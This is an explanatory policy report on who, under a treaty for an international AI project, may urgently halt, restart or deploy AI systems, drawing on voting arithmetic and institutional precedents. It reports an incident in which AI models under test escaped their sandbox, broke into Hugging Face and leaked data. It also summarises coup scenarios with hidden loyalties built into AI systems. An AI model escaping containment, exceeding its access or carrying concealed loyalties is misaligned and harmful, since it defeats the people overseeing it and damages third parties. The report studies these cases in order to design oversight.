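# Delegating Urgent Decisions from Member-State Councils to the Executive of an International AI Project

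## The decision to be made and who might make it

Several proposals call for a treaty under which a group of states would jointly build or restrain advanced AI. A body of member governments would oversee a permanent staff led by an appointed head. Because the governments would meet only occasionally while an AI system runs continuously, the treaty has to specify who may act when something goes wrong between meetings.

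Suppose that a dozen states run a laboratory together. At two in the morning, the monitoring staff see that a model under test has opened a connection to a computer outside the laboratory, which the rules of the test forbid. They could stop the test within minutes, but the treaty requires every member's agreement to suspend a major run, so the duty officer starts calling the member governments. The diplomats who answer cannot agree until their ministers approve, the ministers want advice from national experts, and the experts want logs that the laboratory is still collecting. One government wonders whether the host state has its own reasons for wanting the run stopped. Meanwhile, the model keeps running, and nobody knows whether it is doing something dangerous or the alarm is false.

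### Councils, executives and vetoes

The *council* is the body in which member governments take the project's collective decisions. The *executive* is the appointed head of the project, often titled director-general, and the staff who act under that person. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has a council of this type. According to Chatham House, a British policy institute, each member state has two delegates on it, one for the government and one for the country's scientists, but only one vote, and the council decides by simple majority.

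Under a simple majority, a government can be outvoted and must still accept the result. Under consensus, a decision passes only if no member objects, so every member has a veto. Weighted voting gives members unequal votes, usually by financial share, and may let one large contributor block a decision that the small ones cannot.

*Delegation* means that the council lets the executive take some decisions in its name. Every organisation does this with routine matters such as staff rotas. The dispute is about *predelegation*, in which the council authorises the executive before a crisis to act in stated circumstances without asking again. A treaty can combine this with *later approval*, a vote to confirm or cancel what the executive has done.

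Governments have reasons to keep their vetoes. They pay for the project and are accountable at home for what it does, and they may suspect the executive of favouring the state that hosts the laboratory. Being outvoted could also matter far more in an AI project than in a physics one. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers whether the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across all kinds of mental work) might become a de facto world government. A state that thought this even slightly possible would hesitate to give control to an official it could not overrule.

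Existing practice and current politics both support this. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites, and its board can refer a state it believes is in breach to the UN Security Council. The agency has no authority to act against that state itself, according to the case studies in *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024); it supplies information, and governments decide what to do with it. On AI, President Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He was talking about regulation, not a joint laboratory, but a government with that outlook is unlikely to join a project where other members could outvote it.

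### Takeoff

The pressure to delegate comes largely from the prospect of a *takeoff*, a period in which AI capability rises very fast. The usual explanation is a feedback loop. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which AI systems take over AI research and quickly produce much more capable systems, which are even better at the research. Estimates of the speed vary widely. In a takeoff, a council's papers can be out of date by the time it votes. Delegates who read a safety assessment, send it home for instructions and come back to vote may find that the laboratory has already replaced the system it describes.

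### Where the time goes

*Response time* is the time the project needs to detect a problem, report it, decide what to do and carry out the decision. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) similarly divides an emergency system into detection, alarm and response. It also calls for regular drills in which regulators measure how long they need to halt a training run or withdraw a model from its users. In this scheme, regulators activate the plan when they notice that the risk has passed an acceptable threshold, so there is no separate step for the decision. That may suit a single regulator, but when a dozen governments have to agree, deciding is a separate step and can easily be the longest.

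Delegation does nothing for detection, and nothing for the engineering work of shutting a system down. It replaces the council's deliberation with the executive's. It also removes part of the reporting, because news of the problem still has to travel from the monitoring desk to the head of the project, but nobody has to wait while it travels on to the capitals. Some invented figures for the laboratory at two in the morning make the point:

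| Step | Council decides | Executive decides |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | 40 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Report to the executive | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Report to the capitals and answer their questions | 6 hours | no wait |
| Decide | 30 hours | 30 minutes |
| Carry out | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Total | 37 hours 10 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes |

Delegation saves 35 and a half hours here, nearly all of the response time. If the staff had taken six weeks to notice the problem, the same saving would be about 3 per cent of the total.

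A real incident looked much more like the six-week version. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first unintended internet access to 26 May. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". On 19 July an alert prompted an investigation, and OpenAI began stopping the evaluation runs that day. OpenAI took 54 days from the first unintended access to begin stopping the runs, and the decision itself accounted for less than one day of that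 time.

Waiting for a council can do more harm than the length of the delay suggests, because the wait always comes after somebody has noticed the problem, when an hour's delay can do more damage than it would have earlier. OpenAI, as a company, had no council to consult. Taking another day and a half to consult one would have lengthened the 54 days by less than 3 per cent. But by 19 July the models had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own computing clusters, so a delay of that length could have done more damage then than in May.

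News also travelled slowly between the two companies. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, by the software developer Simon Willison, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and OpenAI got in touch that day, but OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its own models were responsible. Governments could lose days in the same way. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents, which Stan (2026) describes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The channel might shorten such delays in reporting, but it would not settle who may order a stop.

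### Stopping things and starting them

Six decisions could be too urgent to wait for an ordinary council meeting. Most are *halting decisions*, which stop or restrict something, such as a training run or a model's network access. The others are *release decisions*, which start, resume or deploy something and may be impossible to reverse.

| Decision | Type | Can the project undo it? | Cost if it was a mistake |
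|---|---|---|---|
| Pause a training run | Halting | Yes, from the last saved copy of the model | Idle chips and lost time |
| Cut a system's network access | Halting | Yes, usually quickly | Interrupted work |
| Withdraw a deployed model | Halting | Access can return; the outage has already happened | Failures in services that rely on the model |
| React to stolen model weights | Halting, where staff lock accounts and isolate machines | The locks, yes; the theft, no | Lost work, and a thief who knows that staff have noticed |
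| React to a rival's advance | Release, where the project speeds up or deploys early | Often not | Skipped tests and a faster race |
| Resume work after a halt | Release | Staff can stop again, but cannot reverse what happened in between | Whatever the system did in the meantime |

Two of the decisions in the table are reactions to outside events, a theft of model weights and a rival's advance, and each could take more than one form. Model weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Locking accounts after a theft is a halting decision, while releasing a new model early to stay ahead of the thief would be a release decision. The response to a rival's advance could be a telephone call, which needs no special powers, or dropping a safety test, which would be dangerous to delegate.

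Pausing a run does comparatively little harm, at least if the pause is short. For example, seven European states and the European Commission launched a research laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), in December 2026. The participating states plan to provide 100 million GPU hours a year, according to the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026); a GPU hour is one hour's work by one AI chip. If a false alarm stopped all of this computing for a day, it would waste about 274,000 GPU hours, or 0.27 per cent of the annual supply. Withdrawing a deployed model can do far more harm. Hospitals or power companies that have come to rely on it would lose it without notice, and restoring access later would not repair what failed in the meantime.

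Resuming work can look like routine administration but be riskier than stopping it. By 8 July, OpenAI had rebuilt the affected service, tightened its access controls and restarted its cybersecurity evaluations. The models regained internet access that day, and the break-in at Hugging Face followed within the week. OpenAI stopped the evaluations again but could not undo the intrusion, in which one model had copied private evaluation data into a public dataset.

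Publishing a model's weights is an even bigger step, because nobody can recall the copies. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* points out that EFAI's founders want open science but have not yet set the licences under which the laboratory would publish its models and their parameters.

These differences make it easier to argue for an executive who may halt work than for one who may also start it. But if the executive can halt a run alone and only a consensus of members can restart it, a single government can make a one-night pause permanent by withholding its agreement, even when restarting is technically easy. Members who expect this will be warier of granting the power to halt. A treaty therefore has to specify who can end a pause as well as who can begin one.

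### Drafts and precedents

No international project of this kind exists. EFAI comes nearest, but it is still far from one. According to Libnanews, the states are preparing a consortium that will own the laboratory, while the laboratory will hire the researchers, choose the projects and divide the computing time among them. This delegates many decisions about scientific work, but not decisions in a crisis. The laboratory should start operating in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Neither the United States nor China is among its founders. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that those two governments have agreed to hold talks, which fall short of a joint project.

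The debate therefore rests on draft designs and on the record of other organisations. Some of the drafts are unclear about who would make the decision. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single laboratory with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI and calls for methods to abort training at signs of dangerous capabilities, but it does not name the person or body that would give the order. In his own paper, Miotti gives the emergency switch to world leaders in one passage and to regulators in another, although the response times of a head of government and a regulator on shift could differ by many hours.

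*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) still lists the lack of emergency response capacity among the weaknesses of AI governance. It proposes protocols, modeled on the World Health Organization's emergency committee, for several countries to jointly suspend risky experiments, halt the deployment of models or freeze financial flows. Scher and colleagues have drafted a full agreement but concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

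There are three main options for who decides. The member governments can keep every urgent decision and speed up their own procedure, for example with a *silence procedure*, under which a draft decision takes effect at a deadline unless a member objects first. They can instead authorise the executive in advance to act in stated circumstances, subject to later approval or to a *sunset clause*, which ends the power or the measure on a set date unless the members renew it. Or they can fix the response by rule, so that crossing a measurable threshold always triggers a stop, without a decision by the council or the executive at the time.

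## Keeping urgent decisions with the member states

A council could keep every urgent decision and still act much faster than the one in the example above. That council spent most of its 37 hours answering questions from capitals and waiting for ministers, and a treaty can shorten both without giving the executive the decision. The council would probably still be a little slower than the executive. Members might accept that because whoever controls the first very capable AI may gain power that no later vote can take back.

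### Power that outlasts the vote

Governments can usually correct an official who oversteps by dismissing the person, cutting the budget or cancelling the decision. If the official refuses to go, they rely on staff, banks and police to follow the council. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives a reason to think this could fail.

Whoever builds AGI has to decide what it will obey. Developers usually write this down in a constitution or *model specification*, a document that describes how an AI system should behave. In the simplest arrangement, the project's governing board has final authority to interpret and change the document. The board would then control the AGI and the later systems that the AGI helps to build. If AI research speeds up enough, those systems could be so far ahead of everyone else's that the people in charge of them could raise an army quickly, disarm other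 states or sabotage rival laboratories. Nobody could make them give this power back, though they might choose to, for example by publishing the models.

Forethought holds the policy conclusions it draws from this only weakly, since nobody knows how fast or how concentrated such a burst of progress would be. One is that several governments should control the project, so that if one turns authoritarian the others can oppose it. Giving an executive emergency authority would partly undo this, because during the emergency one person would have some of the control that the members had meant to divide among themselves. The emergency might well come during a takeoff, when that control matters most.

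*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how someone could exploit such a position. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Advanced AI could remove that obstacle. The head of an institution could replace its staff with AI systems that obey only one person. The head of an AI project could also build a secret loyalty into systems that armies and ministries later use, or keep the strongest capabilities for a small group.

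In one of their scenarios, the US government puts a Dr Nathan Reeves in charge of a national AI project with "very broad authority". He gradually replaces the researchers with AI systems that answer to him, and has them build a hidden loyalty into every new generation. Outside testers are too far behind to find it. The military deploys the systems, and Reeves eventually uses combat robots to take over the government. In another scenario, a head of state launches a cyberattack, blames it on a foreign power and uses it to justify emergency powers.

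Both stories are fictional, and neither concerns an international project. Reeves also ran an entire national project, which takes far more authority than pausing a training run for two days. The argument is therefore strong against broad emergency authority, especially authority to train or deploy, but much weaker against a narrow power to stop training or deployment.

But even a power to stop things could be abused. Suppose the executive suspects a theft of model weights and locks every account outside the director-general's office. This might stop the thief, but it would also leave one office with sole access to the project's strongest model. Davidson and colleagues list such exclusive access among their main risk factors, and here it would result from what looks like an ordinary security precaution.

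The length of an emergency also matters. Davidson estimates a 40 per cent chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone will bring as much progress as three years at recent rates. By the end of a four-month mandate, a director-general could control systems far more capable than those the members had in mind when they granted it. Seeking the council's approval afterwards would be of little use if the executive no longer needed to obey the council.

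Davidson and colleagues think that many people would seize power only if they happened to find themselves able to, so even a careful appointment based on a good record offers limited reassurance. They recommend that a centralised project give no individual too much unilateral power, and suggest that especially high-stakes decisions could need approval from several senior people or a legislature.

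However, they also name heads of state among the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. Moving a decision from a director-general to a council gives little protection if the votes are divided so that one government controls the council.

### The votes in an "Intelsat for AGI"

The philosopher William MacAskill sets out one way to divide decisions in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He models the project on Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to own and run a global system of communications satellites. He calls the note work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong, but it is specific enough to show who could decide what.

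The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would stop training frontier models for AI research outside the project. That ban would make some emergencies less likely, because a project without close rivals has less reason to deploy a model early.

Countries would vote in proportion to their equity. The United States would hold 52 per cent, and the other eight founders would together hold 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that agree not to train frontier models. The project would sell the remaining 23 per cent in stages to other countries and to companies, but the companies could not vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders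 (six of the nine).

MacAskill lists deploying a model and releasing its weights as major decisions, but not halting or restarting a training run.

| Decision | Votes needed | Who could carry it | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt a training run | More than half | The United States alone | The United States alone |
| Restart a training run | More than half | The United States alone | The United States alone |
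| Deploy a model | Two-thirds, plus six of nine founders | The United States with all eight other founders, or with at least five of them and enough other countries | The United States; any four founders; any group with over a third of the votes |

An urgent halt could therefore happen as fast as the United States could decide on one. MacAskill gives speed as one reason for letting the United States decide most questions. But if the United States wanted the run to continue, the other members would be outvoted, with 48 per cent between them.

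A deployment is much harder to approve. The United States would need another 14.7 percentage points. The eight smaller founders have 15 between them, so all nine founders voting together would reach 67 per cent and pass by a third of a point. If the eight split their 15 per cent equally, each would have about 1.9 per cent, and a single dissenter would bring the total down to 65.1 per cent. Other countries would then have to make up the difference. Four dissenting founders could stop the deployment whatever the vote total, because only five founders would be left to support it.

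These sums assume that all votes are cast. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and the treaty didn't count their shares, only 77 per cent of the equity would carry votes. The American share would then be 52 out of 77, or 67.5 per cent, more than two-thirds. Under the main proposal, the United States would still need the support of five other founders. But the draft treaty in the appendix omits the founders' test and requires only two-thirds of the vote share, so the United States could deploy a model alone. MacAskill can hardly have intended this, since he wants meaningful limits on American power over the most important decisions. Still, a government thinking of joining would want to settle whether company shares count and whether the founders' test applies before it signed.

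The appendix creates a second uncertainty by adding enforcement of the organisation's agreements to the list of major decisions. Suppose the monitoring staff want to stop a run because the company training the model has broken the project's safety policy. Stopping it would require half the votes as an ordinary halt but two-thirds as enforcement. The draft does not specify who decides which threshold applies, and a member who opposed the halt would have good reason to argue for the higher one while the run continued. Listing all halts as ordinary decisions would avoid the dispute.

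### Switches and keys

MacAskill's draft gives no emergency power to an executive. It has no director-general, only a board of governors and one or more companies contracted to develop the AI. It does give the leaders of every founding state *kill switches* that can shut down the project's data centres. These are meant to stop the United States from taking over the data centres once AGI exists, but they would also let any founder halt a dangerous run without a vote. This would compensate for the other members' lack of a majority, since they hold only 48 per cent of the votes.

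The obvious drawback is false alarms. If each of the nine founders had a 1 per cent chance of shutting the project down by mistake in a given year, there would be about a 9 per cent chance that at least one would do so. Members might accept that risk, since a short, unnecessary stop would do fairly little harm.

In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill says that the United States plausibly would not accept the switches, and offers a variant in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy its own. This would be a poor way to halt the project in an emergency. Half of the computing power would be on American soil, so a small founder that destroyed its chips would leave most of the project running. The halt would also be irreversible, because destroyed chips can't be restarted.

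MacAskill proposes a technical lock on releases. If feasible, the project would encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. He mentions *Shamir's Secret Sharing*, a mathematical method of dividing a secret so that a chosen number of parts recovers it and any smaller number reveals nothing. If six parts were required, four founders could block decryption by withholding theirs, even if the host state ignored the vote.

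Nothing similar protects a pause. A founder could stop a training run with its kill switch, and the United States could then win a vote to restart it. Restarting is often the more dangerous step, so it would make sense to move it to the list of major decisions. However, this would also make it easier for a minority to turn a short pause into a long one.

### Speeding up a council that works by consensus

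Many governments would refuse to join a project in which one member held 52 per cent of the votes. If they insisted on consensus instead, the council could easily get stuck. With a dozen members, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of objecting, an urgent proposal would pass only 54 per cent of the time. A silence procedure, which NATO uses, would not solve this because any member can still object. Treaty drafters who want faster decisions than this allows have to relax the voting rule itself in an emergency.

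The original Intelsat kept urgent decisions with its members by lowering the voting threshold when they could not agree in time. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, and 14 kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent. For some of these, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if the members had not agreed after 60 days. The United States still needed allies, but Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5 per cent, so the European members could delay such a decision but not block it indefinitely.

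An AI project could copy the idea with hours in place of days. A halt might need two-thirds of the votes at first and only half after three hours, so that merely unsure members could not delay it for long. A falling threshold would be a bad idea for releases, because the members in favour could wait for it to drop. Intelsat is also weak evidence that a falling threshold works under pressure, because its members took most decisions unanimously and 60 days is a long time in a crisis.

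The European Stability Mechanism (ESM), which lends to euro-area governments in financial trouble, normally requires unanimity for its most important decisions. In an emergency, a majority of 85 per cent is enough, with votes weighted by each member's share of the capital. The European Commission and the European Central Bank must both find that the matter is urgent; the members cannot declare the emergency themselves. The treaty also gives these two institutions other tasks (European Stability Mechanism, 2026).

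Under the emergency rule, only the largest members keep a veto. If every member votes, blocking a decision that needs 85 per cent of the vote takes more than 15 per cent of the authorised capital. That capital is about €709.4 billion, according to the European Stability Mechanism's *Amended Articles 8(1) and 8(2) of the Treaty* (2026), so a veto takes more than about €106.4 billion. Germany and France each hold enough. *European Monetary Fund* (2018), an article in the *Austrian Law Journal*, examines a plan to replace the ESM with a new fund. It notes that some decisions would have needed the support of only 55 per cent of the states, representing 65 per cent of the population, and that even Germany and France would then have lost their vetoes.

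The most useful part of the ESM's rule for an AI project is probably that it separates declaring an emergency from deciding how to respond. The project's monitoring team and an outside safety institute could certify that a decision was urgent, and the members would then vote under the easier rule. The staff would have a formal role in the crisis without being able to act on their own judgement, and a government could not invent an emergency to get around another member's veto. The ESM's 85 per cent threshold would suit the project less well. In MacAskill's scheme all nine founders together have only 67 per cent, so an emergency vote at 85 per cent would be harder to win than an ordinary one.

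Members would be wise to put any such rule in the original treaty. Adding it later could require every state to ratify an amendment, and one state can delay that for years. Italy never ratified a treaty changing the ESM's mandate, and Bonini reported in *ESM* (2026) that Italy's partners gave up asking it to in May 2026.

### Delegates who can vote without calling home

Changing the threshold does not help if delegates still have to wait for instructions. Each government could instead keep a *standing delegate* at the laboratory, with written authority to cast certain votes without asking. That authority might cover any halt of up to three days, but no deployment. A government that disliked its delegate's vote could replace the delegate and call an ordinary council meeting.

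Suppose that, in the invented example, delegates on site took 30 minutes to hear the facts and two hours to vote. The total response time would be 3 hours and 40 minutes, 33.5 hours less than with the ordinary council. By delegating to the executive, the members would give up their control to save only another two hours.

Staffing one seat around the clock would take about five people working 35 hours a week each, so nine founding states would need about 45 people. They would need clearance to see the project's secrets and enough technical knowledge to question its engineers. Their salaries would be trivial compared with the cost of training frontier models, but finding qualified people could be difficult, especially for small states.

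A delegate who votes without instructions is also exercising predelegated authority. Unlike a director-general, though, each delegate answers to one government, which can recall them the same day, and no delegate can act alone unless their state holds a majority.

### Can delegates understand the alarm?

Sceptics can reply that authority to vote does not help a delegate who does not understand what has happened. The first sign of trouble may be a few odd lines in a log that even the engineers cannot explain. A diplomat who has to choose between stopping a very expensive run and ignoring a possible disaster will probably telephone the capital whatever the written mandate allows, because he or she would be personally blamed for a mistake. The decision would then have to wait for the capital's reply, as it did before the mandate.

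This is a real problem, but executives have it too. OpenAI's leaders had no council to wait for and still misjudged the security incident of 5 July. Taking the governments out of the decision would not have made the evidence clearer.

Preparation helps in both cases. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends a risk-monitoring team, separate from the people who manage the risks, that would estimate the probability of a catastrophe at each development checkpoint. It also calls for detailed response plans for events such as the discovery of an unacceptable risk, the theft of model weights or an internal power grab. If delegates had received the estimates all along, they would see an alarm as a change in a figure they already knew. They could vote on a plan they had read and rehearsed instead of drafting one during the emergency.

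Plans cover only what somebody has foreseen. This matters less for a halt, because delegates can agree to one without knowing exactly what is wrong, as long as they know that the staff are worried and that a day's pause would do little harm. They need to understand much more before deciding to deploy or restart, and that understanding is worth the delay.

The objection to American dominance is harder to answer. If a council is fast because the United States has 52 per cent of the votes, the United States is deciding alone. That is tolerable when it decides to stop. But if the other members want to stop and the United States does not, the council is no safeguard unless they have kill switches, which MacAskill doubts the United States would accept.

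One possible compromise would let any three founders order a 48-hour pause, limit how often they could do so, and require a major decision to restart sooner. If the smaller founders held equal shares, three of them with under 6 per cent of the votes could stop the project for two days. The United States might reject this for the same reasons as the kill switches, but it would give up less, since the pause would end automatically and the host would keep its data centres.

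MacAskill has become more hesitant about an international project since he wrote the proposal, partly because he now thinks it more likely that AI research will speed up less dramatically. Slower progress would make an executive less likely to escape the members' control, but it would also give the members more time to decide. It therefore weakens the case for emergency powers as much as the case against them.

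If progress is very fast, even a well-prepared council could decide too late. In the invented example, the delegates need two and a half hours after they receive the alarm, and a model with an open network connection could copy itself elsewhere in that time. Under MacAskill's draft, the contractor's engineers would be closest to the machines, but nothing in it authorises them to stop a run before the board has voted.

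## Authorising the executive in advance

Engineers in that position would have to either wait for the vote while the model kept running, or stop it without permission and hope that the board agreed later. If they stopped it, nobody would know how long the stop should last or who could end it. Predelegation would spare them this choice, because the members would have set the limits of the power when nobody was in a hurry. Governments have similarly delegated authority over nuclear weapons in advance, in case an attack cut commanders off from their leaders.

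### The case for acting first

The members give up less than they might fear, because the council still votes, but after the staff have stopped the run. A mistaken stop loses a night's computing, since the members can restart the run in the morning. If the staff were right to stop it, the members can read the logs and take advice without wondering what the model is doing in the meantime.

The order of events matters most when the members disagree. A council that works by consensus leaves things as they are when it cannot agree, so one government with a commercial interest in the result can keep an active run going by objecting. The same objection has much less effect if the executive has already stopped the run. Drafters therefore have to choose what should happen when governments fail to agree, and for most alarms a stopped run is the safer outcome.

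The executive can also review evidence more quickly than a council. Monitoring staff can show the head of the project a strange log entry in a few minutes, whereas a council needs somebody to explain it to a dozen delegations. MacAskill tentatively favours an international project, but in his note for Forethought he names worse decision-making and bureaucracy among his main hesitations. Allowing the executive to act without a council meeting would partly address that concern.

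One weakness of the argument is that a laboratory's director may be the person least willing to stop its biggest run, because he or she has promised the members a model and a false alarm would be embarrassing. Giving the power only to the director may therefore not help much. It would make sense to let the head of monitoring and the duty officer order short halts too, so that either could stop a run without first waking the director. Only the director could keep it stopped beyond the first few hours.

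### An emergency clause in a draft treaty

Scher and colleagues included an emergency power of this kind in their draft agreement of November 2025. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The organisation in their draft would restrain AI rather than build it. Its Director-General would oversee inspectors and administer limits but would have no frontier model, so there is little danger of the executive seizing power through the project's own AI. A joint laboratory would face that danger, so it could study the clause as a useful example of drafting but could not safely copy it word for word.

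The draft calls its council the Executive Council, but its members are governments, at first only the United States and China. The Director-General heads a separate technical body, serves for four years and can be reappointed once.

The draft's main limits are on the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which is slightly less than developers used for some near-frontier models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

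Normally the Director-General only proposes changes to the rules. Under the emergency clause in Article III, he or she may immediately change the training limits, the size of chip cluster that must be monitored, and the boundaries of forbidden research if "inaction poses a security risk". The draft does not require anyone else to confirm the risk. The change lasts thirty days, after which it needs the approval of the Executive Council, where each member has a veto.

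Suppose a researcher publishes a method for training equally capable models with a tenth of the computation. The Director-General could lower the ban's threshold from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP the same day. Thirty days later, either government could restore the old threshold by withholding its approval. If the two governments had to agree before the change, laboratories would hear about the plan and could hurry to finish their runs before the new threshold applied.

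The draft does not settle whether a government could also cancel the change during the thirty days. Article III lets each member veto the technical body's decisions and makes no exception for emergencies. But the emergency clause keeps changes "in effect for thirty days" and mentions the veto only for the period afterwards. In their notes, Scher and colleagues praise the arrangement for allowing rapid decisions, and add that any council member can veto those decisions. This suggests they want the veto to apply throughout, though they do not discuss emergencies separately.

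If the veto applies from the start, Washington or Beijing could cancel a new limit within the hour, and the government whose laboratories had most to lose would have the strongest reason to do so. If it applies only after thirty days, the Director-General could restrict both superpowers for a month even if one or both objected. They could recall the Director-General, but presumably only by consensus, which the draft requires for all "proactive" council decisions. One solution would be to let the two governments cancel a change only jointly in the first three days, and to let either cancel it alone after that. The Director-General would then have three days to show them the evidence.

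The clause could also be used to loosen the limits, since it refers to "changes" in general. Suppose intelligence agencies report that a state outside the agreement is about to train a dangerous system. The Director-General might argue that doing nothing is a security risk, and raise the limit so that members can train a model to defend themselves. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP. At that rate, about 3,900 chips could perform 10^25 FLOP, ten times the ban's threshold, in thirty days. Members would still have the model after the old limit returned on day 31.

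In this draft, the American and Chinese inspectors would still have to approve such a run, so neither country could use a friendly Director-General to get around the other. A joint laboratory might have no such inspectors, so its treaty should let the executive tighten limits in an emergency but never relax them. Little would be lost, because relaxing a limit is rarely so urgent. The draft already has a slower route, in which the technical body can authorise larger runs for purposes that the Director-General considers safe, subject to the members' veto. The treaty should also forbid the executive to reissue an expired measure on the same grounds. The draft's Article III contains no such ban, so the Director-General could try to announce the same change again on day 31.

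### Pausing a run

Article IV of the draft gives the technical body a simpler power, better suited to the case of the laboratory at two in the morning. If monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the technical body can order a pause in one training run or in a whole class of runs. The pause has no time limit and lasts until the technical body considers it safe to continue.

The general veto seems to apply here too. If so, the government that hosts the run could cancel the pause, even though it may have the strongest interest in finishing the model. Excluding that government from the decision would fix the problem, but on a two-member council the other member would then decide alone.

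The Director-General also cannot disable chips remotely. The draft mentions devices that could do this, but it lets only the Executive Council use them. A pause order therefore works only if the people at the data centre obey it. In a joint laboratory, the executive's own staff would operate the machines. A pause would take effect sooner, but the members would have less chance to resist an executive who abused the power. That risk is another reason to give the head of a laboratory narrower powers than Scher and colleagues give their regulator.

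### Leaving daily work to the director

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a European laboratory that would build AI itself. An executive director would run the laboratory with four other directors, whom he or she could appoint, overrule and dismiss. The leadership would have full autonomy in day-to-day matters, while a board of national representatives would handle high-stakes strategic decisions. The board's votes would be partly weighted by each country's investment, and major decisions would require a weighted supermajority.

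The aim is to protect the laboratory from political interference. If governments decided which research to fund, for example, each might favour projects that helped its own companies. The board would therefore receive quarterly reports and stay out of operations, but it would appoint the executive director and could replace them. The laboratory would also need the board's approval to scale up its work significantly or distribute its models more widely. A group of independent experts would advise the board on both decisions.

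This is a form of predelegation, though the plan has no emergency clause. Pausing a training run would presumably count as daily work, so the director could do it without asking the board. Releasing a model would need the board's approval. The plan thus roughly follows the distinction between halting and release decisions, although it was designed for good management rather than for crises.

Who should decide becomes less clear when a halt would hurt people outside the laboratory. If the director wanted to withdraw a model that hospitals used, the board could reasonably call this a high-stakes matter, and they might still be arguing about who should decide while the model did harm. In some cases, withdrawal might not be possible. Petropoulos and colleagues want to license model weights to selected companies, and a company with a copy can keep running it. The proposal would keep the most dangerous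 models on the laboratory's own servers, where the director could switch them off.

Another gap is that the plan does not list restarting work after a pause among the board's decisions, so the director could treat a restart as routine. The July break-in at Hugging Face followed a restart at OpenAI, so a council would have good reason to want at least an outside check on restarts.

The plan also includes triggers agreed in advance, but these would change how the laboratory is governed. If its models reached certain levels of capability, new checks could take effect, even if they made the laboratory less efficient. Scher and colleagues, by contrast, give their Director-General more freedom as the danger increases. A treaty could do both by giving the executive more freedom to halt work on models as the danger grows, but less freedom to build or release them.

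### Twelve hours to object

The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets officials act unless a large majority of governments objects. Under its *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, any member state can demand a *challenge inspection* of a site in another member state. The director-general of the organisation that enforces the treaty checks that the request meets the formal requirements, and preparations begin. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach its border.

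The treaty's council of governments can discuss the request, but this may not delay the inspectors. The council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members vote against it within 12 hours, on the grounds that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the state that made the request nor the one under suspicion can vote.

This veto is very hard to use. On a council of twelve that included both of these states, nine of the other ten would have to object. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of objecting, the council would stop the inspection only 38 per cent of the time. Silence from two of the ten is enough to let the inspection go ahead, whereas under a silence procedure a single objection blocks a decision.

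The arrangement divides the work sensibly. A government makes the accusation, the director-general carries out the inspection, and the council can stop an obvious abuse. The council also reviews the case afterwards and, if the accusing state abused the procedure, can consider making it pay some of the costs. An AI project could use the same structure for halts. Any member, or the project's own monitoring team, could request one. The director-general would check the request against a short list of grounds and stop the run if it met one, and the council would have 12 hours to vote down the halt.

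However, an inspection does less damage than a halt. It establishes facts, the inspected state may protect sensitive equipment unrelated to the treaty, and the visit can last no more than 84 hours unless that state agrees to extend it. Governments accepted the rule for this limited purpose, which is evidence that such a clause can get into a treaty, but the text alone does not show how the clause would work under pressure.

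Acting quickly also requires available staff. According to the International Peace Institute (2017), the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can start investigating an alleged chemical attack in under 24 hours because it has a permanent inspectorate with its own staff and budget. An AI project would similarly need engineers on duty at night who know how to shut down a run safely. Without them, the executive's authority to act within an hour would be of little use.

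### The High Authority and the coal crisis

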